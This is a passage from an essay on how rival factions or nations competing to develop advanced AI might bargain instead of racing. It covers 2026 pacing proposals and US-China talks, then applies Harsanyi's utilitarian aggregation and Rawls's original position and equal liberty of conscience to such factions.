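The most common reason to race is that someone worse might win. Suppose a rival will continue whatever you do, but will proceed more carefully if you drop out, with a 10% chance of losing control. With the invented numbers from before, dropping out is worth 0.9 × m and racing is worth 0.7 × (0.5 + 0.5m), where m is again the worth of the rival's victory. Dropping out is better only if m is above about 0.64, meaning you consider the rival's victory almost two-thirds as good as your own, even though racing triples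 the chance of catastrophe.

This is a strong argument against dropping out alone, but a weaker one against an agreement. If the rival's victory would be actively bad (m = −0.5), dropping out is worth −0.45, racing is worth 0.175, and an equal joint project is worth 0.225, assuming the rival's half does half the harm its victory would. The joint project loses its advantage only if the rival's victory would be at least as bad as your own would be good. Each side can make the same argument about the other, and may exaggerate how bad its rival is.

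Rivals may refuse to stop. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that when the American and Chinese governments met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that China naturally saw American proposals for limits as "a trap". Roussel and colleagues report a similar objection from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which argued that a one-sided American pause would give China an enormous advantage. The institute noted that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan for superintelligence, with investments of over $53 billion, shortly after prominent researchers called for a ban.

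A country that takes these worries seriously could still accept too much risk. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), officials could come to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. A race would also divert money from safety research and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on it.

Another reason to race is to build a lead and use it to work on safety. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a leader whose rival is six months behind and initially gets about 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops to work on safety, the rival has less to learn from it as the gap closes, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six.

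But the leader has to be willing to stop, and it cannot stop for long. In the same model, some rules that reduce the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe increase the total risk. They slow the leader late in the transition, when AI is most capable, which lets the rival catch up at the most dangerous stage. Protecting ideas from theft or slowing the rival's research would make the lead last longer, though the rival might see this as proof that it must race harder.

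Whoever captured a joint project could dominate everyone, as with a jointly built enforcer. In the invented example, if a small group had a 22% chance of seizing the joint project, each faction's expected value would fall from 0.45 to about 0.35, no better than racing. The winner of a race could also fall to a coup, so the comparison depends on how much easier it would be to capture a single project than one of several. Separate projects under a common speed limit would avoid this problem but be harder to monitor.

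### Proposals to slow down together

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay that called for slower AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Over 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government in an open letter to back international work on the tools that pacing would require. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

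On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI. Gan concludes that, in his model, the accord would not slow the race because each lab would still have as much to gain from speed, although the audits could reduce risk by improving safety work.

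The United States and China agreed in late September to hold what the White House calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments plan a channel for warning each other about dangerous AI incidents, but experts don't expect them to discuss technological cooperation or comprehensive rules, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. McGuire believes China is behind but close enough to think it can catch up. President Trump has made clear that he doesn't want to share the American lead, which would rule out the kind of exchange in *The IAEA Solution*.

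By 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was describing the dialogue as under way, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He said the two countries were setting up the warning channel and expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. These steps could build trust, but they do not limit how fast either country develops AI.

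More ambitious proposals would restrict or pause AI development. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a possible regime with international verification, limits on the computing power used to train AI, and restrictions on research. It recommends that governments start by tracking AI hardware and sharing information about data centres, so that they can restrain development later if they judge it necessary. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would have the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040.

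Gan points out that any long pause becomes harder to sustain if computing power keeps growing, because a cheater could then advance more quickly and leave the other side less time to respond. In his illustrative example, the time the follower needs to catch up with the frozen frontier falls from 12 months at the start to under six months after two years. The two countries would have to spend more and more on monitoring, and after about 19 months the monitoring would cost more than the agreement was worth to them. If they carried out matching, verified safety research during the pause, the agreement could last about 25 months. If monitoring cost half as much, it could last nearly 32 months, but Plan A's pause would have to last 60.

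## Harsanyi's veil of ignorance and the sum of expected utilities

So far each faction has asked whether a deal is better than what it could win for itself, so a stronger faction could always hold out for more. The economist John Harsanyi looked for a standard that doesn't depend on strength. He gave two main arguments for judging arrangements by the sum of everyone's utilities, only one of which uses a veil of ignorance. Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) opens with the concession that the idea of adding utilities, in its naive form, had not survived criticism from the Pareto school of economists.

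### An equal chance of being anyone

Suppose a poor person recommends a distribution of income that heavily favours the poor. Mongin and Pivato (2018) point out in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that nobody else can tell whether this person is trying to be impartial. If the person did not know their own income, or anything else that might bias them, the doubt would disappear.

In 1953 Harsanyi proposed judging social arrangements from this position. His mature version has three premises:

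- An impartial observer, who has an equal chance of being each member of society, chooses between gambles as expected utility theory requires.
- One arrangement is better than another exactly when this observer would prefer it.
- When the observer imagines being a particular person, they take on that person's tastes and rank outcomes as that person would.

It follows that the best arrangement is the one with the highest average utility:

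W = (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n

Utility here is the measure used in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of choice under risk. If an outcome has a utility of 60 for the ecologists, they find it as good as a 60% chance of total victory and a 40% chance of defeat.

The assumption of equal chances is controversial, because not knowing the odds is different from knowing that they are even. Rawls rejected it and thought the chooser should protect against the worst position instead of averaging. If observers could choose their own probabilities, each might arrive at a different weighted sum. Mongin and Pivato object that defending equal chances as simply fair defeats the purpose of the veil, which was to derive as much as possible from ignorance with minimal ethical assumptions.

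### A sum without a veil

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, from 1955, concerns people who know exactly who they are. It assumes that each person's preferences between gambles follow expected utility theory, and that the social ranking of those gambles does too. It also assumes the Pareto principle: if everyone is indifferent between two options, they are equally good, and if someone prefers one and nobody prefers the other, the preferred one is better. The social ranking must then take this form:

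W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b

The weights a₁ to aₙ are positive, and b is a constant that makes no difference to the ranking.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain where the addition comes from by dividing fruit between two people. The same reasoning works for two factions. Suppose a coin toss decides whether both factions get a future worth 60 to them or both get one worth 0. Now suppose it decides instead which faction gets 60 while the other gets 0. Either way, each faction has an even chance of 60, so both are indifferent, and by the Pareto principle the two gambles are equally good. If V is the social value of a pair of scores, then:

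½ V(60, 60) + ½ V(0, 0) = ½ V(60, 0) + ½ V(0, 60)

If we set V(0, 0) to zero, then V(60, 60) = V(60, 0) + V(0, 60), so the value of satisfying both factions is the sum of the values of satisfying each alone. An egalitarian might object because the second gamble always leaves one side with nothing.

The theorem allows the weights to differ. To make them equal, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being.

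### What the sum recommends to rival factions

Harsanyi was writing about individual people, and he wanted moral judgements to depend only on them, not on the "separate interests of a superindividual state or of impersonal cultural values". Factions often stand for such values. Deep ecologists, for example, want to preserve ecosystems for more than their own benefit. The mathematics still applies to factions, because it only requires each party to rank gambles consistently, but it then gives weight to a moral view simply because a faction holds it.

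A chooser with an even chance of being an ecologist or a welfarist would want the highest average score, and therefore the highest total. If w is the welfarists' score, the total on the frontier is:

total = w + 100 − w²/100

The total rises until w reaches 50, because up to then each extra point for the welfarists takes less than a point from the ecologists. The ecologists then get 75, for a total of 125, compared with 100 from the race. But at even odds the welfarists expected 50 from the race anyway, so the ecologists get the entire gain. The chooser would reject giving each side 61.8, even though that would reduce the total by only 1.4 points.

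The best total doesn't depend on the balance of power. If the ecologists had an 80% chance of winning, they would expect 80 points from the race and lose 5 points by accepting the chooser's plan.

Tomasik's example of paperclip and staple factions, which both want only steel, shows how little fair shares matter behind this veil. The factions' scores add up to 100 however the steel is divided, so the chooser is indifferent between an equal division, a fair coin toss for all the steel and giving everything to one side. Only waste lowers the total, so the chooser would object to a fight that destroyed a fifth of the steel but not to a conquest that destroyed none.

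If each faction's value were convex in its share, the chooser would even prefer conquest, because one faction with everything would get more value than two factions combined with half each.

Equal shares give the highest total utility when both factions have the same concave utility function. In the logarithmic model of the United States and China, 5,000 units each gives a total utility of about 7.4, while a split of 9,000 and 1,000 gives 6.95 and a winner-take-all contest gives 4. The case for equality here comes from diminishing returns, and the veil only ensures that the total includes both sides' utilities.

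### Putting both factions on one scale

These totals assume that a point for the ecologists is worth as much as a point for the welfarists. Expected utility theory doesn't support this, because the size of a unit on each faction's scale is arbitrary. Let k be the number of ecologist points that one welfarist point is worth. The weighted total is then highest when the welfarists get 50k, up to a maximum of 100:

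| Value of k | Welfarists' score | Ecologists' score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 93.75 |
| 1 | 50 | 75 |
| 1.2 | 60 | 64 |
| 1.5 | 75 | 43.75 |
| 2 | 100 | 0 |

Doubling the value of a welfarist point changes the best outcome from a compromise that gives the welfarists nothing extra to their total victory. Every compromise on the frontier is best for some value of k. Without an agreed scale, the aggregation theorem therefore rules out the race but doesn't determine which compromise is best.

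A common solution is to score each party from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best. Mongin and Pivato note that several economists have derived a rule of this kind, known as relative utilitarianism. The running example similarly sets defeat at 0 and victory at 100 for both sides. But the result depends on which outcomes are included. Suppose the ecologists realise that a lifeless Earth would be as far below defeat as defeat is below victory. If that becomes their new zero, each of their old points shrinks to half a point. This raises k to 2 and gives the welfarists everything, even though neither side has changed its mind about any of the original futures.

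Harsanyi relied on empathy to compare different people's utilities. Mongin and Pivato doubt that empathy is enough, since someone today could take on some of Cleopatra's or Shakespeare's relevant features but presumably not all of them. Moral disagreement makes it harder to rely on empathy, because a welfarist may be able to imagine admiring a wolf hunt as an ecologist does but still think of this as imagining being wrong.

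According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, he also answered people who think such comparisons are meaningless, arguing that anyone who satisfies his premises must act as if they were comparing utilities, even if the facts don't determine how to compare them. Factions that sign a deal worth 60 to the welfarists and 64 to the ecologists are in effect setting k at 1.2. This shows that they cannot avoid an exchange rate, but not which rate is right.

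### Whom to count

Counting factions equally would let a movement double its weight by splitting in two. Counting members avoids this but makes the outcome depend on recruitment. If there were twice as many welfarists as ecologists, and each member's utility matched their faction's score, k would be 2 and the welfarists would get everything.

Weighting factions by power can produce a bargain that one side would refuse, though it looks more realistic. If the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning and are given four times the welfarists' weight, k is 0.25 and the welfarists get 12.5, less than the 20 they could expect from the race.

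The wild animals belong to neither faction. A chooser who might turn out to be one of them would probably care a great deal about their suffering, and the welfarists could fairly object that leaving them out prejudges the dispute. The ecologists could reply that including only beings that can suffer leaves out species and ecosystems. Deciding who is behind the veil can therefore settle much of the dispute before anyone chooses.

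### Fair chances and fair results

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that Harsanyi's sum gives no weight to the fairness of a lottery. Suppose one option gives A a utility of 1 and B a utility of 0, while another uses a coin toss to determine who gets the 1 and who gets the 0. The expected total is 1 in both cases, so Harsanyi must be indifferent. Diamond preferred the second option because it gives B a "fair shake". Many people would likewise prefer tossing a coin for the steel to handing it to the paperclip faction.

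Harsanyi replied that a "great lottery of life" had already given everyone an equal chance of being A or B, so a second lottery would add nothing. This reply will not satisfy someone who thinks a chance of having been born someone else is no substitute for a real chance now. Mongin and Pivato cite Grant and colleagues (2010), who argue that lotteries over who one is and lotteries over what happens need not follow the same rules.

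People who care about equality also have to decide whether they want equal chances or equal results. In an example from Adler and Sanchirico, A gets 3 and B gets 1 for certain under one option, while the other uses a coin toss to give one of them 4 and the other nothing. The coin toss gives each an expected 2, but its result is always more unequal. A winner-take-all contest at even odds also combines perfectly equal chances with the most unequal outcome possible.

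A rule that favours equal results can reject a gamble that every party prefers. Mongin and Pivato compare two coin tosses, each of which decides which of two parties gets the higher score. The scores are 9 and 81 in the first toss, and 25 and 64 in the second. Each party expects 45 from the first and 44.5 from the second, so both prefer the first. But a rule that adds the square roots of the scores favours the second by 13 to 12, whichever way the coins land. An egalitarian who follows this rule must explain why the two parties should not have the gamble they both want. Harsanyi's sum of expected utilities avoids this problem when the parties agree on the odds.

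### Whether the result is utilitarian

Utilitarians want to maximise total well-being, but Harsanyi's utilities describe choices between gambles. The economist Amartya Sen objected that well-being and utility in this sense might be different quantities. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person with 10 and another with 0 have a total of about 3.2. Both pairs have the same total well-being, so a utilitarian would be indifferent, but the sum of utilities favours the equal pair. In that case, Harsanyi's theorem would support prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone worse off.

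Weymark's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991), which helped to spread Sen's objection, describes the rules that Harsanyi's theorems support as "weighted utilitarian", in quotation marks. Greaves defends Harsanyi in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. She thinks people who spoke of amounts of well-being before modern decision theory had no single exact scale in mind, just as someone who calls one box twice the size of another could mean its height or its volume. If so, Harsanyi was free to choose a scale based on gambles, and the dispute is "a semantic storm in a teacup". But Greaves accepts that his theorems establish only a weighted sum.

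Sen's worry matters in practice for factions, even if Greaves is right about the word. Suppose two factions are dividing a single resource. One has utility linear in its share, and the other is more cautious, with utility proportional to the square root of its share. If both score victory at 100, the possible deals lie on the same curve as in the running example, and maximising the sum gives the first faction three-quarters of the resource and the cautious one a quarter. This is reasonable if the cautious faction gets most of what it wants from a small amount. If it just dislikes gambling, it gets a smaller share because of its attitude to risk.

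### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, but rivals for power often disagree about them. The two overconfident rivals from the bargaining example, who each put their own chance of winning at 70%, both prefer fighting to an equal split. By the Pareto principle, fighting is then better, even though its costs would leave only 0.8 of the prize between them.

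The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity". An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident. He had proved in 1995 that if two parties want different things but agree on at least one comparison, no social ranking can both follow expected utility theory and respect all their unanimous preferences unless their probabilities are identical.

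One solution is to respect unanimous preferences about outcomes but not about gambles, since a faction has authority over what it values but can be wrong about its army's chances. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) proposed a milder restriction that respects unanimity only when the parties agree on all the relevant probabilities, which would still rule out the agreement to fight.

Mongin and Pivato show that even this can go wrong. Suppose there are three possible situations, with probabilities of 49%, 2% and 49%, and a plan fails only in the second. A secretly learns that the third is false, and B secretly learns that the first is false. Each is now 96% sure that the plan will work, so they agree on the plan and its chances. But their combined information proves that it will fail. Rivals with secret intelligence about each other could easily end up in this position.

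### The period before an intelligence explosion

In an essay for Forethought, Moorhouse compares early AI agreements to a choice behind a partial veil. Nobody knows who would come out ahead after an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI dramatically speeds up its own development. He argues that the more evenly rivals share this ignorance, the more their agreements will resemble those that maximise total welfare. Once they learn who is stronger, the terms will depend more on what each side can threaten. Early deals might therefore distribute resources better, as well as saving more of the surplus.

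The comparison works very well when rivals have the same kind of value and even odds. Suppose the United States and China are choosing what fraction of all resources the winner must leave to the loser. Each has a 50% chance of winning, so its expected utility is the average of the winner's and the loser's utilities, which is what Harsanyi's observer would maximise. In the logarithmic model, both countries would, out of self-interest, choose half.

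The two countries agree less as the odds become more uneven. With logarithmic utility, each country's preferred share for the loser equals its own chance of losing. If the United States has a 60% chance of winning, it will want the loser to get 40%, while China will want the loser to get 60%. If the American chance rises to 80%, those shares become 20% and 80%. President Trump's unwillingness to share the American lead suggests that at least the US government already thinks the odds are uneven.

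Factions with different values are behind a much thinner veil. At even odds, the ecologists do not know whether they will win, but they know they are ecologists. Both sides can see that the plan with the highest total gives the ecologists 75 and the welfarists 50, which is no more than the welfarists would expect from the race. Doubt about winning gives both sides a reason to make a deal but no reason to count each other's points, so they would still have to bargain over how to divide the gain.

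Overconfidence can also create an agreement that only looks like a choice behind a veil. If the United States and China each put their own chance of winning at 70%, both will want the loser to get 30%, and they can agree immediately. But they agree because each expects the other to lose, and whoever loses will get less than the 50% both would have chosen if they had thought the odds were even.

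## Rawls's veil of ignorance and equal liberty of conscience

In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) describes a thicker veil, behind which people do not know even their own convictions. He argues that they would not give any conviction the power to suppress the others.

### The original position

Rawls imagines people choosing, once and for all, the principles that will govern the basic institutions of their society. He calls this imaginary situation the original position and the people in it the parties. Behind their veil of ignorance, they do not know:

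- their wealth, social position, talents or generation
- their moral and religious convictions, or whether most people share them
- their own psychology, including how much they dislike risk
- how rich or advanced their society is
- how likely any of these possibilities are

The parties behind the veil do know the general facts of economics, politics and psychology. Since they all have the same information, an argument that convinces one of them convinces them all. Nobody can hold out for better terms, because nobody knows which terms would favour them.

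Rawls wanted to keep bargaining power out of the choice. He criticises the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite's analysis of two musicians, Matthew and Luke, who have to divide their playing time. Matthew, a trumpeter, would rather both of them played at once than neither, while Luke, a pianist, would rather have silence. This gives Matthew the stronger threat, and Braithwaite's method awards him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls points out that if Matthew did not care at all whether Luke played, the same method would let Matthew play whenever he liked.

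To give the parties something to aim for, Rawls assumes that they want primary goods, which are liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social conditions for self-respect. These goods are useful for almost any plan of life. Each party wants as much of them as possible and does not mind if others have more. The parties also want to remain free to revise their deepest aims.

According to Rawls, the parties would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, including freedom of conscience. The second allows economic inequality only if everyone has a fair chance at the better positions and the inequality benefits the worst-off. Rawls calls the latter condition the difference principle. The first principle has priority, so a society that can secure the basic liberties may not trade them for wealth. The parties select these principles from a list of the major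 theories of justice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*. The argument therefore tries to show that the two principles are better than the alternatives on the list, and an unlisted principle might be better still.

The parties in the original position are individuals who also care about their descendants. Rawls mentions states and churches as possible parties in other versions of the choice, but he does not use them in his own. To apply his reasoning to factions, we have to imagine that their members do not know which faction they belong to.

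### When maximin is reasonable

The maximin rule tells a chooser to compare the worst result of each option and take the option whose worst result is best. Rawls illustrates it with three options whose results depend on unknown circumstances. The last column adds what each would yield on average if the circumstances were equally likely:

| | First circumstance | Second circumstance | Third circumstance | Average |
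|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | −$700 | $800 | $1,200 | $433 |
| Option 2 | −$800 | $700 | $1,400 | $433 |
| Option 3 | $500 | $600 | $800 | $633 |

Maximin selects option 3, which guarantees at least $500. Option 3 also has the highest average, so this example does not show which rule to follow when maximin and maximizing the average disagree.

Rawls does not recommend maximin for most decisions. He thinks it is reasonable under three conditions:

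- The chooser has little or no basis for estimating probabilities.
- The chooser cares very little about getting more than the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options could have results that the chooser could hardly accept.

Rawls argues that the original position meets all three conditions to a high degree. The veil hides the probabilities, and the two principles guarantee a satisfactory minimum. A rival theory such as utilitarianism might permit serfdom or other serious losses of liberty if these produced enough benefit for everyone else.

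A real contest for control often meets the third condition, because defeat may be unbearable. Whether it meets the second depends on what the factions value. Ecologists who would be content with one protected continent might care little about getting more, but Tomasik's paperclip faction would value each additional ton of steel as much as the last. The first condition fails whenever factions have a reasonable estimate of their odds of winning.

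### Equal satisfaction or equal resources

If we apply maximin to the utilities of the ecologists and welfarists, each side gets about 61.8 points, because at any other point on the frontier one side gets less than that. Harsanyi's chooser would reject this equal result.

This version of maximin also needs a common scale, but changing the scale affects it very differently. If one welfarist point is worth two ecologist points, maximizing the total requires complete victory for the welfarists. Maximin instead gives the welfarists only 41.4 of their own points and the ecologists 82.8 of theirs, because the welfarists need fewer points to be equally well off when each one counts for more.

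Rawls himself applies maximin to primary goods, not to utilities. He judges who is worst off by what people have, without asking how satisfied they are with it. The earlier example of two factions dividing a single resource shows the difference. One has utility linear in its share, and the cautious one has utility proportional to the square root of its share:

| Rule | Shares of the resource (linear, cautious) | Utilities (linear, cautious) |
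|---|---|---|
| Highest total utility | 75%, 25% | 75, 50 |
| Maximin applied to utilities | 61.8%, 38.2% | 61.8, 61.8 |
| Maximin applied to the resource | 50%, 50% | 50, 70.7 |

The parties start from equal shares and would accept an unequal split only if it left even the smaller holder with more than an equal split would. That cannot happen here because the total is fixed. It could happen if, for example, one faction were much better at making the resource grow and would share the proceeds.

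Measuring resources also means that a faction doesn't get a larger share for being hard to please. Suppose faction A gets one point from every 1% of the resources, while faction B needs 10% for each point. Applying maximin to utilities would give B about 91% of the resources, and both would score about 9. Equal resources would give A 50 points and B only 5. Moving from equal resources to equal scores would lower A's score by more than 40 points to raise B's by about 4, though B might still think equal resources unfair.

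### The argument for equal liberty of conscience

Freedom of conscience is the part of Rawls's theory most relevant to a struggle between factions, since factions often disagree about whose convictions everyone should live by. Rawls has the parties assume that they may have moral or religious obligations they must be free to honour, but they do not know what these obligations are or how many people share them.

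One possible rule would let the dominant doctrine suppress the others. Rawls argues that anyone who accepted this rule, gambling that they would end up in the majority, would show that they did not take their convictions seriously or greatly value the freedom to examine them, even if they were more likely than not to win the gamble.

A utilitarian rule would permit suppression only if it increased the overall balance of satisfaction. Utilitarians can reply that suppression would never do so under reasonably favourable conditions. Rawls answers that the parties might as well guarantee their freedom directly, since they would gain nothing by leaving it to a calculation and could lose a great deal if the calculation favoured suppression.

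The parties would also refuse to trade some of their liberty for wealth, because people who regard an obligation as absolutely binding cannot neglect it in return for better means to their other aims. Nobody in the original position knows which doctrines are strong, so nobody there has a reason to accept an inferior liberty, as a weak minority in real life might wisely do to avoid worse repression.

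The choice also binds later generations. Rawls imagines a father who must justify the choice to his son. The father cannot know which convictions his son will hold, so it would be irresponsible not to protect his son's freedom. If he accepts equal liberty, the son cannot reasonably complain that his father neglected his interests.

Rawls allows a government to limit equal liberty of conscience to protect public order, but only if it can show, with evidence and reasoning acceptable to everyone, that harm is reasonably certain. He compares two kinds of intolerance. Locke and Rousseau would have denied toleration to some groups because they thought those groups endangered civil peace, and experience could have shown them that they were wrong. Thomas Aquinas defended the death penalty for heretics because he thought corrupting the faith was worse than counterfeiting money. His premise was a matter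 of faith, so experience could not have corrected it.

### Where the argument needs maximin

The special weight of conviction can sometimes justify refusing to gamble on belonging to the majority, even without the maximin rule, which this refusal resembles. Suppose 90% of people share the dominant faith. Harsanyi's chooser, who goes by average utility, will reject suppression if each member of the minority would lose more than nine times what each member of the majority would gain. So this chooser will also prefer equal liberty if the majority would gain only a little convenience and the minority would lose what it holds most sacred.

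The result can change if believers want everyone to live by their faith. Suppose that, by their own standards, supremacy is worth 100, equal liberty 60 and suppression 0. A gamble with a 90% chance of supremacy and a 10% chance of suppression has an expected value of 90, so a chooser who maximizes expected value will take it. The strength of people's convictions cannot settle this case, because stronger convictions increase the value of supremacy as well as the harm of suppression. A chooser who follows maximin will pick equal liberty, since it guarantees 60 and the gamble might yield 0. Many factions that bid for control presumably resemble these believers.

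Rawls has another reason for refusing the gamble, which he calls the strains of commitment. People who make an agreement in good faith must have reason to believe they could keep it even if it turned out as badly as possible for them. A believer who regards an obligation as absolute could hardly promise in good faith to abandon it if she found herself in the minority, however small the chance of that. This reason therefore does not depend on maximin.

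The same reasoning counts against some lotteries. Powell worried that the loser of a coin toss for a throne might fight anyway. On Rawls's account, the two sides could not even agree to the toss in good faith if they knew that neither could accept losing.

Equal liberty can also be hard to accept. Someone who thinks heretics lead others to damnation may find tolerating them as painful as a minority finds obeying the majority. Rawls accepts that any principle may demand large sacrifices from some people, and he would drop this argument if every alternative carried similar risks. He thinks the two principles carry less risk because they don't require anyone to give up their freedom for life for the sake of a greater good to others. This reasoning is persuasive for believers who mainly want to practise their own faith, but less so for those whose faith requires them to rule.

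### Harsanyi's attack on maximin

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argued that maximin leads to absurd decisions. Suppose someone in New York can choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago, but to take the Chicago job she must catch a plane that might crash. Maximin requires her to stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is and however much she prefers the Chicago job. By the same rule, she could never cross a street or drive over a bridge.

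Harsanyi also denied that anyone can avoid using probabilities. If you choose a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins over one that pays $100 if the candidate does not, you are acting as if the candidate had at least an even chance. Someone who follows maximin similarly acts as if the worst outcome were almost certain. Harsanyi saw no justification for assuming that you will almost certainly be the worst-off person in society. He defended his own assumption of equal chances partly as a way to give everyone's interests the same initial weight.

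Harsanyi's best-known example against the difference principle concerns two patients with pneumonia and enough antibiotic for only one of them. One patient is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer with the antibiotic. According to Harsanyi, the difference principle would require giving it to the cancer patient, who is worse off, even though the other patient would benefit much more.

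Rawls replied in 1974 that maximin applies to society's large institutions, not to small-scale decisions such as how a doctor treats patients. Harsanyi called this "a singularly inept defense" because a whole country can face the same choice about how to allocate medical care to hundreds of thousands of people.

Rawls's book contains a better reply to the Chicago example. The traveller can estimate the risk of a crash and cares a great deal about getting more than the dull job, so the example fails the first two of Rawls's conditions. Rawls also accepts that giving up a possible gain to improve the minimum becomes irrational once the gain is large enough and the improvement small enough. He argues that real institutions do not present such extreme choices, because equal liberty and fair opportunity limit the inequalities those institutions can produce. This reply is less reassuring for factions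 competing for the whole future, because they could face much more extreme choices than a normal society does.

Harsanyi's essay uses examples such as medicine, education and saving for future generations. A reader could accept all of them, reject maximin as a way to divide wealth, and still support equal liberty of conscience whenever suppression would harm the minority far more than it benefited the majority. Harsanyi thought his theory and Rawls's would usually have similar practical results.

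Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that the disagreement is a moral one that people mistake for a technical dispute about decision theory. Rawls's refusal to use probabilities expresses ideals of autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's assumption that you have an equal chance of being anyone expresses an impersonal concern for everyone's utility. If Moehler is right, a faction cannot choose between maximin and maximizing average utility just by working out which is more rational. It also has to decide whether a larger total could justify asking one side to accept less than it could get under other terms.

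### What people choose behind a veil

Some researchers have put volunteers behind a simple veil to see what they choose. In experiments published in 1987, Norman Frohlich, Joe Oppenheimer and Cheryl Eavey asked groups of five students to agree on a rule for distributing income. The students considered four rules:

- Make the lowest income as high as possible.
- Make the average income as high as possible.
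- Make the average as high as possible while guaranteeing a minimum income.
- Make the average as high as possible while limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes.

The students discussed these rules without knowing which income class they would be in. After a group had agreed unanimously, the experimenters assigned its members to income classes at random and paid them accordingly. In their 1992 book *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer reported on 81 groups, including some from later experiments in other countries. About 78% chose the highest average income with a guaranteed minimum, and 12% chose the highest average with no guarantee. Only one group chose to make the lowest income as high as possible, the rule closest to the difference principle.

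These groups wanted protection from poverty but still cared about income above the guaranteed minimum, so they did not meet Rawls's second condition. The results are evidence against the idea that anyone who does not know their own position will naturally follow maximin. They do not refute Rawls's theory, because the students risked modest sums in a random draw, while Rawls's parties choose for a lifetime without knowing any probabilities.

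In five studies with 2,508 participants, published in *PNAS* in 2023, Laura Weidinger and colleagues asked people to choose a principle for an AI assistant that would help a group whose members had unequal advantages. The assistant could either prioritise the worst-off members or maximise the group's total gains. Participants who did not know their own position in the group chose to prioritise the worst-off more often than those who knew it, and neither attitudes to risk nor politics adequately explained this difference. Those who did not know their position also mentioned fairness more often when explaining their choice.

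When participants later learned their positions and could choose again, those who had first chosen behind the veil were more likely to stick with their original choice, even if switching would have benefited them. This is mildly encouraging for rivals hoping to make a deal before they know who is stronger, though keeping a promise is much easier when little is at stake. The studies also offered only two principles, so they cannot show whether participants would have preferred a guaranteed minimum.

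In both sets of experiments, the veil hid people's positions, but they still knew what they believed, since experimenters cannot make people forget their religion. The results are evidence about how people divide money and other resources, but only very indirect evidence about whether believers would choose equal liberty.

### Whether the original position is neutral

The philosopher Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that the original position is not neutral between ideals of life. He argued that wealth and personal liberty are very useful to someone with a private plan of life, but less useful to someone whose ideal depends on how people in a community live together. Adina Schwartz similarly objected that a person who discovers she is a socialist might find it unacceptable to live in a society based on a preference for more wealth over less.

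Rawls points out that nobody has to accept more primary goods than they want. A monk can refuse wealth, but refusing it does not help Schwartz's socialist, who objects to how her whole society works and not just to her own income. In a later paper, *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good*, Rawls denied that his theory is arbitrarily biased towards individualism, and said that it also uses ideas such as the political virtues and the good of a well-ordered society.

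Even if this reply works for citizens who share a state, Nagel's objection is harder to answer for factions competing over the whole future. The ecologists want ecosystems to survive everywhere, and being free to admire them does not achieve this. Guaranteeing them a territory would help, but the welfarists would still object to the suffering inside it. Equal liberty works best when each side can live by its convictions without controlling what the other side does.

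### The believer's complaint

A believer might object that the veil hides the most important fact, that her doctrine is true. If her faith is the only way to salvation, choosing principles without knowing this seems to treat its truth as unimportant.

Rawls denies that his argument requires scepticism or indifference to religion. A believer may still think that others are gravely mistaken and will miss salvation, but she cannot expect them to accept less liberty than she has or to let her decide their religious duties. Rawls argues that if people of different faiths can agree on any principle, it must be equal liberty.

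She could answer that she is not asking for special treatment, because her principle requires everyone, herself included, to obey God and accept the truth. Rawls recognises that this principle is perfectly general, but he objects that the parties could not agree on whose interpretation of God's will to follow, so each would insist on an equal right to decide. He also argues that an intolerant sect has no right to complain if others refuse to tolerate it, because they would be treating it as it would treat them.

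These replies explain why the believer cannot expect her rivals to accept her terms, but not why she should want an agreement with them if she expects to win. She could accept that equal liberty is the only principle everyone could agree to and still think that saving souls is more important than reaching agreement.

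## What counts as a fair share

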